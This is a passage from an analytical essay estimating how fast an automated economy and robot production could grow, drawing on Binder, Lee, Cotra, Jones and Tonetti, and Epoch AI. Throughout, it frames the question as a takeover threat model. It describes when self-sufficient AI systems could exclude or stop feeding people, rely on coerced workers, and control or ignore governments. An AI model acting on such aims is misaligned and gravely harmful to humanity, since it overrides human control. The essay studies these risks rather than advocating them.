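| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Emergency running means round-the-clock shifts, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between that and every hour of the week. At that level, it would double every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything.

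Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. If capital sat in unfinished buildings for an average of two years, the doubling time under emergency running would rise from about 10 months to 17, not counting the effect of costlier mining. Binder thinks robot crews could build factories in three to six months, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Capital would wait about half the construction time on average, because builders keep adding materials until just before the factory opens.

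Consumption matters more. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The goods going to people would grow at the same rate for as long as people kept their share of output.

The results depend more on the cost of robots and computers than Binder's essay suggests. He writes in the essay that a tenfold increase in their cost would not make a significant difference, but in his technical results it lengthens the doubling time under emergency running from about 10 months to 18. A tenfold increase is not an extreme case. Binder's main estimate assumes $30,000 robot bodies and takes the computing power needed to match a human brain from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range covers a factor of ten thousand. Binder expects any extra cost to shrink quickly as AI becomes cheaper to run.

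Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 other rich countries, using coarser tables, and got similar results. The doubling time ranges from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data he distrusts. When a reader asked about China, he replied that he could not find reliable data but expected somewhat faster growth, because Chinese industry uses more labour.

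In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up about 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction about 20% instead of 5%. No country has industries in those proportions, and the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines the switch to them, which takes several years. The change in proportions is also why Leontief's success with steel is only modest support for Binder. Leontief's prediction covered five years in which the proportions stayed roughly the same, while Binder has to assume that the recipes still hold when some industries' share of output is sixteen times what it is now.

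### Faster production without new inventions

Binder then drops the assumption that robots would work exactly as Americans did in 2017. Firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap, and full automation would reverse this. He estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of the worker's wage. Leaving equipment half-built or making it last longer than necessary would become costly, because the same resources could be multiplying elsewhere.

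Some savings are fairly obvious, since an automated mine needs no offices, payroll department or cabs on its vehicles. If firms dropped such things and built as quickly as the best builders do now, the maximum growth rate would be 0.88 a year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Binder is more confident in these savings than in any others he considers.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts thirty years is a sensible purchase when investments return 5% a year. But if the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out, and almost all of the machine's working life would add next to nothing to its value at purchase. However, Binder's figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become are weak, because they come from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and aren't based on measurements.

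The most surprising savings come from old methods. Manufacturing has mostly progressed by replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also increases the amount of machinery that has to exist before anything gets made. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. With cheap robots, the 1947 mill would be the better choice. If labour is treated as free, the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947.

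For 97 products that have changed little enough to compare, such as aluminium and electricity, Binder let a computer program pick the method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 that made growth fastest. The doubling time is about seven and a half months if he uses only the safest comparisons and removes what exists for human workers, and about four and a half months if he includes everything. His central range is four to eight months.

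He doubts that existing methods could go much faster, partly because delays become more important as growth speeds up. If capital can produce b times its own value in a year, and new capital takes T years to start working, the growth rate satisfies:

g = b × e^(−gT)

If the productivity of capital, b, is 2 and the building time, T, is half a year, the doubling time is about seven months. Doubling b to 4 shortens it only to about five months. Beyond that point, reducing T helps more than raising b.

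### How learning shortens the doubling time

None of these calculations includes a learning curve, which describes how far the cost of a robot falls as the industry's total production rises. If the cost halves, the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar could not find trustworthy data for robots, so they looked at other industries. In energy, production had to double two to ten times before costs halved. The economy as a whole needed about three doublings, and computer chips, a famous exception, needed only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar think robots would probably need one to five doublings.

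This makes a large difference to long expansions. The times below assume that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Thousandfold expansion | Millionfold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 20 years |
| Five | 7.5 years | 9.4 years |
| Three | 5.4 years | 5.9 years |
| One | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

With learning, the first few doublings take most of the time, so the total hardly depends on whether the doubling time eventually falls to a week or an hour. The dispute about nanotechnology therefore matters much less if nanotechnology arrives only after robot factories have spread. The two times in the bottom row are almost identical because, with one doubling per improvement, the calculation gives an infinite number of robots after two years, which is impossible.

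In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling times. To shorten the doubling time from a year to a week, the growth rate has to double nearly six times. If each of those increases takes three doublings of production, production has to double about 17 times, which would turn 100,000 robots into about 13 billion in a little under six years.

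The learning curve is less convincing for products other than robots. So few humanoid robots exist that the first doublings of cumulative production would come easily, but doubling cumulative steel production would mean making as much steel as people have made in all of history.

It is also unclear how superintelligence would affect the curve. One participant in the discussion of their post suggested that it might learn ten times as much from each robot, and so reach any given doubling time with a tenth as many. Another asked whether, by the same reasoning, a group of mediocre ten-year-olds could match Tesla's robots by building ten times as many. That seems a fair objection to assuming that greater intelligence only reduces the number of robots needed to reach a given doubling time.

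### What dollar figures can show about physical growth

Binder can use tables in dollars to estimate how fast physical industry could grow, even though full automation would change almost every price. The maximum growth rate depends on the physical recipes, and prices only determine the units. If materials in the toy economy doubled in price, a dollar's worth of machines would use twice as many dollars' worth of materials, but a dollar's worth of materials would need only half as many machines to produce it. The two changes cancel out, and g is still 0.72.

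The problem is that each industry combines different products. A dollar of machinery might buy part of a forklift or part of a machine for making advanced chips. If fast growth mainly needed the products that are hardest to make, the industry's average recipe would give too optimistic an estimate. One reader of Binder's post thought computer chips were a plausible example, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy would need, and that starting more plants could compensate for long lead times. But he had not studied the question in detail, and accepted that a larger industry could contain a hidden bottleneck.

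Physical growth also differs from growth in gross domestic product (GDP). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, calls growth explosive when measured annual world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak. An economy that doubled its robots and steel might or might not meet that standard, depending on how statisticians valued goods whose prices were collapsing. Binder does not convert his results into GDP. He is right to count physical output when the question is whether people would run short of land and energy.

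The review calls high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted, partly because the prediction applies economic models in conditions where nobody has seen them work. This objection also applies to Binder, because although his recipes describe real factories, nobody has observed an economy that reinvests everything and makes its own workers.

### Who would want so many factories

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. The reader argued that as long as people remained in control, the economy could grow no faster than their desire for more things. Someone replied with a comparison to landing on an alien planet and building ever larger automated factories there. The builders would not need the local animals as customers, and could push them aside if they were sitting on something useful. People in control of AI might also keep building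 because of an arms race. The objection is reasonable for an ordinary economy but weak for a race for resources, because the contestants want the factories themselves.

An engineer in the same discussion thought Binder's estimate was too slow. His own, much cruder estimate for a machine shop that builds copies of itself was also about a year with human workers. He estimated that running the shop day and night and making everything five times smaller would cut the doubling time to about five weeks. The smaller size helped most, because many industrial processes run about five times faster at that scale, though some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not. Small machines also make small products, so he suggested letting them multiply first and then using them to build a full-sized economy. If that worked, some advantages of small machines would be available long before nanotechnology.

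Binder considers his estimate conservative because it leaves out new technology. Trammell and Korinek, who study growth theory, find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if nobody automated research, although economists usually expect growth in rich countries to depend on new ideas. They also find that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are, so it remains unclear whether people could keep buying what they need.

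But Binder does assume one very large technological advance, full automation. He acknowledges that anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and calls this "a claim about technology rather than economics". The automation would have to include nearly all the work in mines, power stations, building sites and factories, though it could leave out doctors and babysitters.

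## The case for decades: physical work that still needs people

People who expect exclusion to take decades doubt that machines will soon be able to run mines, power stations and factories by themselves. Until machines can, an AI that got rid of people would also shut itself down.

### What AI would have to do without people

Planned Obsolescence lists the work that self-sufficient AI would have to do if every human died. To keep running, the AI systems would need robots to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. Later they would have to replace materials that ran short and deal with the heat and pollution from their industry.

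Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. But they could exclude people sooner. AI systems that still depended on some human workers would have a reason to keep those workers fed, but no such reason to feed anyone else.

Ability alone would not make AI self-sufficient. If AI could run power plants but people were still running them when disaster struck, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the electricity failed. Cotra expects the AI industry to close the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for within a couple of years, because its companies are lightly regulated and like new technology. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over the supplier's part of the work.

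Some AI systems might survive on salvage without meeting the full definition. Chips and solar panels last for years, so a few systems could perhaps run on old ones while their robots slowly rebuilt the industries that make them. But they would be starting with salvaged equipment, whereas Binder's doubling times assume working mines and factories.

### Why Lee expects a long wait

Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is fifty years, while Cotra's is under ten. Lee also sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never exist. In his debate with Cotra, he says that engineers first have to build a robot with all the physical abilities of a person. He estimates that it would take another ten to twenty years to go from that prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

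Cotra thinks the world may make about ten thousand humanoid robots a year. Going from ten thousand to 100 million in ten to twenty years would be fast. It takes about 13 doublings, or one every nine to eighteen months, which is close to the growth rate of Binder's economy. Most of Lee's fifty years is therefore the time it takes to develop a robot good enough to build in large numbers.

He expects a long wait partly because human hands have a great many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that training data is hard to collect because engineers don't have sensors that could record what a human hand feels. Others reply that different sensors could make up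 for this, as lidar and radar make up for the limits of cameras in driverless cars.

Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. Binder agrees, noting that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, a pair of rigid, cable-operated fingers with no sense of touch. These examples show that a skilled controller can do a lot with poor hands, but not that the work would be quick or cheap. Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

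Lee concedes part of this. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs, so robots' poor hands are one of his weaker reasons.

Lee's argument about durability is stronger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal from minor injuries. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, no business will want the robot, however well it works when new. Cotra asked whether extrapolation would be justified if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee said that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but that repair costs are a separate problem.

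Frequent breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair one another. Suppose each robot works for seven days and then stands idle for a day while another robot fixes it. If it spends one of its seven working days repairing another robot, it has six days in every eight, or three-quarters of its time, for other work. Lee accepts that an AI needing only a thousand robots could get by even if they broke down weekly, but supplying spare parts for hundreds of millions of them would be difficult.

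Lee also thinks matching the human body might take a completely different technology, just as aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways but cannot land on a branch. Cotra replies that AI might skip conventional robots and develop small, partly biological machines, the route that the case for days relies on. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades.

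### Odd jobs and unwritten knowledge

Even if robots could do 99% of the work in most places, the remaining 1% would be scattered all over the world. Lee's examples include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the robots get stuck. He expects companies to keep choosing simple, specialised robots and hiring a person to carry parts to them, because that is cheaper than buying a humanoid robot that can fetch the parts itself.

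Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of these odd jobs at around the same time. She compares them to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays together because their training covered such a broad range of material. Programmers had automated earlier tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, one at a time. The comparison is reasonable, but language models learned from text people had already written, and no similar record exists of people repairing pumps or crawling under floors.

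Some of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people have never written it down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. More ordinary plants also rely on tacit knowledge. According to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report on humanoid robots in factories, experienced workers in chemical plants can tell from a machine's noise and vibration what is happening inside it.

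Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on these jobs, because automating them is profitable. She adds that AI might also learn well enough to work out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and trial and error. Her first answer points to a weakness in Lee's thought experiment, in which the experts vanish before anyone has learned from them. If automation were gradual, robots would work beside the experts for years.

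Lee doubts that automating chip factories would be so profitable, since most routine tasks there are probably automated already. Cotra replies that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, cannot expand fast enough to meet demand, so anything that helps build and staff new factories would be valuable. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that a shortage of experts whose knowledge is hard to pass on is limiting expansion. If so, robots that can only do routine work would not relieve it.

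### Why delivery robots and driverless cars spread slowly

Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects that they needed too much repair and human help for a business with thin profit margins.

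Driverless cars took longer than people expected for a different reason. Ten years before the debate, the driverless taxi company Waymo already had software that handled about 99% of situations correctly. Nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which meant a hundred times fewer mistakes. Waymo now has a working system but still needs years to build cars and get permission to use them.

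Cotra thinks software was the main obstacle for driverless cars, and she expects AI to become much more intelligent in the next ten years. Binder argues that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a delay of a few years hardly changes the forecast.

Regulation might add to the delay, but governments have found it hard to contain profitable technologies. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives the example of England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and banning machinery exports. From the 1780s to the 1840s, workers left anyway, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints.

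Starship's slow growth is weak evidence about a race for resources, because the AI systems in that race would not need to profit from delivering food. Waymo's experience is more relevant. An AI that wanted to survive without people would have to handle rare failures as well as common ones, and driverless cars show that the rare ones can take up most of the development time.

### How many people an AI economy would need

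AI might need only a small number of people long before it is self-sufficient. Cotra asked Lee to imagine millions of robots and a few thousand unskilled workers taking instructions from the AI. Lee thought a few thousand was far too few. He first guessed tens of millions, but later said he didn't know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He expects a large number mainly because the odd jobs are so spread out.

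Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, count the people it needs and track how that number changes. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly sided with it.

Lee's hundred million workers would be little more than 1% of the world's population. They would need food, housing and medical care, so the AI economy would have to support more people than that, but it could still have no use for most of humanity. Because the machines could not run without them, the workers might be able to protect everyone else, but only if enough of them refused to work at the same time. So even if Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is fifty years away, most people could be excluded sooner.

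### How one slow task can limit a whole economy

Economists have a more general version of Lee's argument. If production requires every task in a set, the slowest one limits total output, however fast the others become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these slow tasks weak links.

Suppose a factory makes one unit of a product a day, which takes twenty tasks with one worker on each. Machines then take over nineteen of the tasks and can do them at any speed needed. The factory still makes one unit a day if the twentieth worker continues alone at the old speed, but it makes twenty if the other nineteen workers move to the remaining task.

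Real production is usually a little more flexible, because extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti describe this with a standard formula:

output = (Σ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can make up for another. At σ = 0 there is no substitution, as in the factory example. For any σ below 1, output is zero if any task stops completely. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

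The table shows how much output rises when machines take over nineteen of twenty equal tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them.

| Elasticity σ | Freed workers do nothing | Freed workers move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

The gain is 20^(σ/(1−σ)) if the freed workers do nothing, and twenty times larger if they all move to the last task. Jones and Tonetti use the less favourable assumption to estimate the effect of AI doing unlimited amounts of all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

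Binder assumes instead that everyone whose job disappeared could do the work that remained. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

Erdil and Besiroglu made a similar argument in a 2023 review of nine objections to very fast growth. In their example, a tenth of the tasks remain unautomated and σ is 0.5, so output rises a hundredfold once people and equipment move to those tasks. They warned that this result assumes unlimited machines. If AI added only nine times as much work as people already did, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They also had no good way to tell how many tasks would remain, and the gain could be spread over decades.

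### When freed workers could not fill the gap

Binder's reply fails if the freed workers cannot do the remaining work. An office worker who loses her job to software cannot immediately adjust a chipmaking machine, and she may live thousands of miles from the mine that needs workers. If the remaining work requires years of experience, it can expand only as fast as people can learn to do it. AI instructions through an earpiece would help with simple manual jobs, but less with jobs that depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

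The reply also depends on how much labor "one task in twenty" represents. Production can grow twentyfold only if the tasks that still need people take up a twentieth of all working hours. If they already took up half, moving everyone to them would only double output.

The workers also have to be alive and willing to work. If the race excluded the people who did the last essential task, its growth would stop. The competing AI systems would have a strong reason to keep those people working until robots could replace them, and very little reason afterwards.

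Jones and Tonetti's full simulation does allow workers to move between tasks, so it doesn't conflict with Binder on that point. Growth is slow in their main scenario because automation is slow. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines are plentiful and workers are equally good at every task, output per worker is proportional to

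(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, the historical pace of automation raises output per worker by about 2.5% a year. If robots instead took over half the remaining tasks every year, output per worker would grow about 2.7-fold each year.

In the simulation, annual growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy improves as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. That is impossible, but it means the model predicts explosive growth, which happens only when machines take over the last weak links. The historical estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT how much of each industry's work machines were doing.

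Physical tasks will probably remain longest. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy tend to be hard for machines. Walking, sight and dexterity improved over millions of years of evolution, but there was no selection for skill at chess. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on comforting patients with dementia, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring old buildings for several decades. Of these, an economy that only built more machines would need only the rewiring.

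Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, argues that the dispute is almost entirely about when robots will match people at general physical work. It puts that date around 2030, whereas Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. The post seems right about the source of the disagreement, but it gives little support for the 2030 date, which rests on AI's rapid progress at computer tasks and an assumption that physical tasks will follow. The blogger also thinks that ordinary hardware engineering has replaced software as the main obstacle, which is the opposite of Cotra's view.

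Weak links do not necessarily protect people. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they could delay AI's benefits but bring some of its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. People's food supply is also a chain of essential tasks, and it could fail while the machine economy is still small.

### What humanoid robots do at work in 2026

Measured deployments are a better guide to robots' abilities than demonstrations, although most of the figures come from companies that make or use the robots. One of the longest trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group says the robot, Figure 02, showed that the technology can be useful in real production. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on humanoid robots in car plants, says the robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250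 hours over eleven months. That is under thirty hours a week, less than a full-time employee works. The robot did the same job throughout, loading a part about every 50 seconds, and BMW published no human time for comparison. According to the report, humanoid robots slow down or stop when a part or its position changes.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo robots that load and move parts at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory. They take 35 to 40 seconds for a job that a skilled worker does in about 15. In a year they handled 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours of running time. The 1,000 hours appear to be the total for all the robots, since one robot working at that speed could handle 60,000 parts in about 625 hours. If so, each robot worked for about two hours a week.

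The Kuavo robots succeed more than 98% of the time. A robot that failed on 2% of its attempts would still fail about every half hour at that speed. It might recover by trying again, but if it needed a person's help each time, one worker could look after only a limited number of robots.

Other robots are faster. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that the G2 robot taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. It also reports that sewing robots made by Aitu can separate pieces of one type of fabric 97% of the time. Aitu expects a robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. But its chief executive told 潮新闻 in June that the robots worked at only 20 to 30% of human efficiency and needed different hands for different jobs, so the payback estimate probably assumes long hours or a low price.

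In the United States, the parts maker Schaeffler uses a robot called Digit to carry 25-pound baskets of components. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* says the robot works two four-hour shifts a day and replaced one worker, who moved to inspection. IIoT World puts the robot's cost at $10 to $25 an hour, against about $20 for a new employee, and says it must work inside a plastic cage for safety.

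These robots are far less productive than those in Davidson and Hadshar's payback calculation, which each do the work of six labourers. The Kuavo robots work at about 40% of a skilled worker's speed, and even the G2 would have to run day and night to do the work of four people.

There is even less evidence that robots can replace workers in the industries that matter most for self-sufficiency. Texas Instruments has bought humanoid robots for its chip plants, but New Market Pitch found no data on what they do there. At UBTECH's new humanoid robot factory in China, some of the company's robots already help build others. Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините*, a Bulgarian report, says they unpack, stack, load and carry components alongside human workers. If the factory relies on people for everything else, it could not build a copy of itself without them.

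So far, the record fits Lee's prediction that robots would take over single tasks while people did the rest. Aitu's need for several kinds of hand also supports him. The bearing factory gives Cotra some support. Its robots could not grip parts steadily at first, but engineers fixed this with about 15,000 practice grasps and adjustments to grip force and software, which suggests better control can make up for some of the hardware's limits. None of these trials tests her main prediction, that robots will learn unfamiliar jobs quickly once AI is more generally intelligent.

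Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. City News Service reports that Chinese shipments should rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, which counts against his view. He would also want to know how often the robots break down and what repairs cost. The bearing factory's robots have reportedly met their target for time between failures, but the report doesn't include the target.

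## Which industrial bottlenecks would set the pace

Robots good enough to replace factory workers would still have to be made in a factory. Somebody would have to build that factory and supply it with metal, precision parts and electricity. Each of these has a lead time, the time from the decision to build something to its first output. Lead times today range from a few months for a Chinese car plant to well over a decade for a mine.

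Long lead times would prevent any industry that depends on ordinary new mines from doubling every month. Lead times would still allow an industry to double every year, but its owners would have to start building far more than they currently need.

### How many robots the world can make

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Manufacturers made more four-legged robots (about 81,000) and robotic arms (about 570,000), but output grew more slowly, doubling every ten months for four-legged robots and every eight years for arms.

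Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend in humanoid robot production. Output is easy to double when it is very small, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

The growth in humanoid robot shipments has continued so far, though counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research (2026) gives more than 22,000. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a Chinese industry body's claim of over 40,000 from China alone, which may include machines that the other counts leave out. Counterpoint's figure is nearly four times its figure for the same months of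 2025, which fits a six-month doubling time. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

But few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint found that 13% of them went to manufacturing in the first half of the year, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that deal with the public in places such as parks and shops. The Chimelong theme parks in China expect to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. Demand for robots like these is weak evidence of how fast production would grow if robots could do industrial work such as running a steelworks.

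Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as they could get. New factories would be the first delay. In China, builders could finish one in six to nine months at best, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries it takes over two years, but converting an existing car plant takes only six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take perhaps 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants, so a shortage of workers is unlikely to prevent this.

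Precision parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, a type that suits joints such as the thigh. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 robots a year, about thirty times the output of 2025. This would be possible only if no other buyers got any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers in total.

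Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because they need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Other parts would then run short. Today's output of torque sensors and of the encoders that measure a joint's position is enough for 1.25 million robots a year, and today's output of servo motors is enough for about 4.5 million.

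All these estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière do not model a superintelligence directing it, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which they expect to become important only after the first few waves of production. Their figures are best read as a forecast of how an industrial explosion would begin.

### What wartime surges show

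Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies to estimate how fast production could grow once the demand existed. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after each shock, and the doubling time implied by the later rate.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
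| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

They conclude that a shock typically multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This range leaves out the two extremes. The factor rose more than fourfold for synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, but by only about a fifth for drones.

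The scenario assumes a shock at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoid robots a year and doubling that every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. The shock would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, output would be roughly 44 to 170 times higher, or about 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Denain and Rivière lower their estimate when they consider factories and reducers. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving about two years of full-speed production. They call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Even if each robot did the work of four people, ten million robots could replace only about 1% of the world's workers. After three years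 of frantic production, AI systems would therefore still rely on people for most physical work.

The wartime figures are good evidence that output of a complicated machine can double in well under a year, and keep doing so for several years, when spending is almost unlimited. They are much weaker evidence that a whole economy could grow that fast. America built its tanks partly by taking over car factories, along with their workers, steel and electricity. A whole economy can't grow this way because it has no other industries to take resources from, and the American economy came nowhere near doubling in any year of the war.

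Synthetic rubber is probably a better guide to industries that would have to start from scratch. Building that industry took four years, even with huge amounts of government money and the urgency of war. Drones are evidence that production can sometimes expand faster. Their makers went from small workshops to more than two million drones a year without first building large factories. A machine that people can assemble on a bench from parts already in mass production avoids many of the delays.

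A race between AI systems would also differ from a war economy in ways that could make it faster. Wartime governments were always short of workers, but in this race each new robot would add to the workforce. Production of military vehicles collapsed when the fighting ended, whereas AI systems racing for resources would have no obvious reason to stop.

### How long mines, chip factories and power plants take

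Most of the equipment a larger economy would need takes longer to build than a robot factory. The lead times below are either typical or taken from well-known recent examples.

| Project | Lead time | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factory | 6–9 months in China at best, over 2 years in the West | Permits, setting up production lines |
| Large solar farm | About a year to build | Permits, waiting for a grid connection |
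| US grid connection for a new power plant | Nearly 5 years from application to operation, for typical plants finished in 2023 | Queues, studies, scarce transformers |
| Large gas turbine | 3 years or more for many orders placed in 2025 | Too few turbine factories |
| Advanced chip factory | About 3½ years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona | Scarce equipment and expertise |
| Nuclear reactor | 4 years in Japan in the 1990s, 10 years at Vogtle in Georgia | Regulation, lost experience, some physical limits |
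| Mine | Over 10 years of exploration and studies, about 2 of planning and permits, 2.6 of building | Finding and testing ore, permits |

AI could shorten these delays by very different amounts, depending on what causes them.

Delays from permits could disappear almost at once if AI systems controlled the government or ignored it. Much of the wait for an American grid connection is also administrative, because engineers have to study how each new plant would affect the network and hundreds of applicants are in the queue. Capable AI could do the studies in days, and a factory with its own solar panels next to it would need no connection. Little of a reactor's lead time comes from physics either, as the two nuclear plants show. Builders in Japan finished a large reactor two decades before Vogtle's third reactor, in less than half the time.

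Scarce equipment is harder to deal with. A buyer can pay to get a gas turbine sooner, but then another buyer waits longer. Making more turbines requires more turbine factories and more special castings, and the castings require more foundries. AI could redesign the turbine to avoid the scarce part or run the existing factories better. Otherwise it has to expand each supplier in turn, and the delays add up.

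Chip factories have the longest chain of suppliers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also unwritten. One reader suggested to Binder that chips might be a hidden bottleneck, which could appear after the economy's fourth doubling rather than at its first. That seems plausible, because the economy could grow at first by using up slack in the supply chain.

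Physical processes take up the smallest share of most lead times, but that share is the hardest to remove. Concrete needs time to harden, and a silicon wafer takes about three months to go through the hundreds of steps in a modern chip factory. Mining requires drilling to find out how much ore a site holds. AI could choose better places to drill by reanalysing old surveys, and could run many drills at once.

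A critic of Forethought's study also objected that interest rates during an AI boom would be too high for anyone to finance new mines. The objection is reasonable, because if investors could double their money in a year by building robots, a mine that produces nothing for three years would have to return at least eight times its cost. But AI systems with their own robots could use some of them to dig a mine without borrowing money. Those robots couldn't build other things in the meantime, but if a copper shortage was holding up everything else, the AI systems would have good reason to use them for mining.

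### Why a long lead time does not by itself limit growth

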